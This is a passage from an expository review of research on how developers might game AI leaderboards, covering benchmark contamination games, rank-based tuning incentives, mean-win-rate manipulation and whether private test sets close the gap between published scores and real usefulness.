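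The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but real leaderboards are easier. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. With 57 subjects there are far too many to check, but Gordienko and colleagues still found the exact answer for every model with standard optimisation software. On a large leaderboard, the best tasks for catching one rival are also nearly the best for catching the others. If tuning a task lifts a model past 2,000 rivals, the model gains 2,001 points on those rivals and 2,000 on the rest. If every task costs the same to tune, a developer can therefore come close to the best answer by choosing the tasks on which its model would pass the most rivals. The developer also only needs a set it can afford, which may not be the cheapest.

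### Assumptions about training

The NP-hardness result and the formulas are proved, and the shares come from real leaderboard scores, but the training is hypothetical. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task lifts the model to the top of that task's ranking, and in their calculations they set its score on that task to 100 percent. They also assume that training on a task leaves the model's scores on other tasks unchanged and takes the same effort however far the model climbs.

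Real training on test items can achieve much less. The largest Gaperon model gained only 15 points on ARC-Challenge. In the invented example above, a model with that gain on every task would still not reach the top of the average. The shares for averaging and mean win rate are therefore probably too low for a developer whose training works this imperfectly. But training on one task can also improve performance on similar ones, which would let a developer train on fewer tasks.

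Mean win rate also has a weakness that does not involve training, which is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose a model earns one point for each model it beats on each task, and model X beats model Y on three tasks out of five. X leads by three points to two. Y's developer then submits a copy of Y that scores slightly lower on every task. X now earns two points on each of the three tasks where it beats Y, for a total of six. Y earns one point on each of those tasks and two on each of the other two, for a total of seven, and takes first place.

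In rankings based on votes between pairs of models, a model's position can also depend on which other models are included. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved other models up, usually by one to seven places and in one case from 19th to 4th. Stanford's HELM project switched from mean win rate to average scores in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on the set of models. Pairwise majority avoids this problem when comparing any two models, but it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither of the two leaderboards had a cycle at the top.

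### When does everybody contaminate?

Knowing how many tasks it would take does not tell a developer whether the effort is worthwhile. After building the Gaperon models, Godey and colleagues wrote down a simple game in which each developer chooses a contamination level c, from 0 for no benchmark data in training to 1 for nothing else. A developer's payoff is

m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ,

where the developer pays γ only if c is above 0. The first term is the gain from scoring better than rivals, whose average contamination is c̄, and m measures how much that gain is worth. The developer loses α per unit of contamination because the model becomes worse at other things, and γ is a fixed cost of contaminating at all. The probability of detection is p(c), which rises from 0 to 1, and β is the loss if outsiders find out. The expected penalty is therefore βp(c).

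The rivals' choices enter only through −mc̄, which the developer cannot change. To decide whether to contaminate, it compares

(m − α)c − βp(c) − γ

with zero. If m is no larger than α, each unit of contamination loses at least as much in quality as it gains in relative score, so nobody contaminates. This holds however weak the detection is.

If m is larger than α, a developer keeps adding benchmark data until a little more raises the expected penalty by as much as it raises the net gain:

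βp′(c*) = m − α.

It then checks whether the total benefit at c* covers the fixed cost. If it does, contaminating at c* is the best choice. Every developer in the model has the same costs and benefits, so they all choose the same level.

For example, let m = 1, α = 0.4, β = 1, γ = 0.05 and p(c) = c². The best level is 0.6/2 = 0.3, and the benefit before the fixed cost is 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. That exceeds 0.05, so every developer contaminates at 0.3. Because nobody gains on anybody else, each ends with −0.26 from the costs alone. Each would have ended with 0 if nobody had contaminated, but a developer who stopped alone would fall behind and end with −0.30.

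As the penalty β rises from 1 to 1.8, the best level of contamination falls gradually from 0.3 to about 0.17. Above 1.8, the benefit no longer covers the fixed cost, so everybody's level drops straight to zero.

The best level of contamination also depends on the shape of the detection curve. With p(c) = c², a contamination level of 0.1 has only a 1 percent chance of detection. If detection instead followed √c, the chance would be 32 percent, and no level would give a net gain at β = 1. The condition βp′(c*) = m − α would then identify the worst level, because it identifies the best one only when the detection curve gets steeper as contamination grows. Godey and colleagues think that current methods rarely identify mild contamination with confidence, which would favour a moderate amount.

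These conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, but nobody has measured m, α, β or γ. Godey and colleagues argue that m probably exceeds α because the field values benchmark scores more than the quality of a model's writing. They chose not to search their own training data for leaked benchmark questions, partly because they expected their model to be compared with others whose developers had not done so either. The game also assumes that each increase in contamination brings the same gain, but their experiments showed diminishing gains at high levels.

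### When the reward depends on rank

In the contamination game, a developer gains a little from every extra point, but on a real leaderboard one extra point may bring nothing or first place. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model rewards that depend only on rank. Each developer has a model of fixed underlying capability and chooses how much to tune it. The developer then receives the reward for its rank, minus the cost of tuning.

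They prove that any pure equilibrium, meaning a set of definite choices that no single developer would want to change, ranks the models by their true capability. The weakest model is then last with or without tuning, so its developer gains nothing by tuning and stops. The second-weakest model now stays ahead of it without tuning, so its developer stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger model in turn. The only possible pure equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tunes.

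That equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard,

cost of just overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for its rank.

Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second place, and the developer of the weaker of two models can overtake the stronger one by spending 3 on tuning. The weaker model's developer does so, and the stronger model's developer responds by tuning more. Eventually catching up is no longer profitable, so the weaker model's developer stops. The stronger model's developer then has no reason to keep spending on its lead and cuts back, which makes it profitable for the weaker model's developer to start again.

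Tuning a model to a leaderboard is most worthwhile when a small improvement would raise its rank and the higher rank is worth much more. Small improvements change ranks when scores are close together, whether they are all high or all low. If only first place brings customers, the incentive to tune is concentrated among models near the top. If rewards decline gradually with rank, the incentive is weaker at every rank.

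The theorem covers only developers who choose without randomising. Developers who randomise could still reach an equilibrium, as the solver and the auditor did in the earlier model of audits. The leaderboard might then sometimes rank the weaker model first.

Chen and colleagues also study train-before-test, the shared training described earlier, which they call tune-before-test. Extra training brings diminishing returns, so a model that has already had a lot is harder to improve. They prove that more shared training never makes it easier to overtake a higher-ranked model, and with enough of it, nobody has a reason to tune further.

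To see how much shared training this might take, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. Without shared training, 18 extra steps were enough for some model to overtake the next one up. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps. At eight examples per step, the extra training rises from 144 examples to about 3 million.

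The larger figure is extrapolated from the fitted curves rather than taken from an actual training run. All the models came from one family, with size used as a proxy for capability, whereas real competitors start with different amounts of tuning. The proofs assume that a more capable model always scores higher after the same amount of tuning. A weak model that had memorised the test answers would violate that assumption.

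Someone also has to pay for the shared training. Chen and colleagues assume that the benchmark's designer values a correct ranking more than the cost of producing it. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) make the less favourable assumption that private benchmark makers receive only part of the value a valid benchmark creates. They prove that such makers invest less in keeping the benchmark valid than would be best for society.

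### Can competition improve the models instead?

Chen and colleagues hold each model's capability fixed, so all the effort in their game goes into tuning. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead lets developers invest in real capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. Each developer maximises its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs.

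They prove that this game has a pure equilibrium if returns to investment diminish fast enough. The difference from Chen and colleagues' game arises because a small improvement here only slightly raises the chance of winning a comparison, whereas in the earlier game it can bring a whole rank's reward at once.

Raman and colleagues also ask whether competition makes models alike. If all developers are equally good at producing each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their strengths differ, they may specialise. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive in its own speciality as in the other capability. At equilibrium, neither invests more in the other capability because a little more investment would return only half its cost.

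Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, the two developers have quite different production methods, but their models have almost the same balance of capabilities. The leaderboard gives one capability 65 percent of the weight, and both developers put all their investment into whichever activity best improves it.

Raman and colleagues studied data from the leaderboard LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. They found that developers improved most in categories where they lagged behind competitors, but kept some of their strengths. The top of the leaderboard became more crowded, while usage spread across more developers. These are observed trends, so they do not establish that the leaderboard caused them. If Chen and colleagues are right about neighbouring ranks, a more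 crowded top makes tuning more tempting.

Whether large prizes encourage tuning depends partly on whether competitors can respond by doing better work. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model a contest in which people can raise their scores through creative effort, which works better for those with more ability, or mechanical effort, such as trying many settings by brute force. The organiser values only the creative effort. They prove that competition leads low-ability contestants to put in too much mechanical effort, and that concentrating prizes on the top performers reduces this problem by encouraging more creative effort.

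That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who argue that a large gap between neighbouring prizes makes tuning worthwhile. But in their analysis, developers cannot win by building a better model. A large prize for first place could therefore encourage real progress early in a model's development and tuning in the last weeks before release, when the model's underlying capability is nearly fixed.

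Qiu and colleagues tested their account on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. A language model counted the creative and mechanical techniques in each script. High-ability contestants used clearly more creative techniques than the others, but about as many mechanical ones. The contestants competed before ChatGPT appeared, so the evidence may not carry over to companies building language models.

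### Do private test sets solve the problem?

A benchmark designer can also keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated what might happen next. Six imaginary AI companies competed on 13 benchmarks for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models made decisions for the companies, their funders and a regulator, while customers followed fixed rules. Each company's model had six capabilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety.

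For each benchmark, the study measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When all the benchmarks changed from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of them and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten runs. In a version where simple rules replaced the language models, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

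The gap could widen because the private tests gave slightly different weights to the six capabilities. The clinical benchmark gave knowledge a weight of 0.65, but the companies had invested more in reasoning, which the 13 benchmarks together rewarded more. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning, and reasoning carries the remaining 0.35 of the weight. Its public score is 0.605. If the private version weights the two capabilities equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. (All of these numbers except the 0.65 weight for knowledge are invented.)

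When Dave and colleagues gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of runs. The results also depended on the set of benchmarks. If the simulation began with a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based version, presumably because the test gave the companies a reason to invest in knowledge earlier.

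The simulation provides limited evidence about tuning because it combines leaked questions, practice on the task and differences in test design into a single change of weights. In the rule-based version, 93 to 96 percent of the change in the gaps came directly from scoring the same capabilities with different weights, and very little came from companies changing their investments in response. The main risk it shows is that what a private test measures may differ slightly from its public description, which could happen even if no developer tuned to the test.

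Dave and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test, not predictions. They chose the benchmark weights and customer needs themselves, and they did not check whether any real private test shifts credit this way. A designer could look for such a shift by giving the same models the public and private questions and comparing which capabilities best explain the scores on each.
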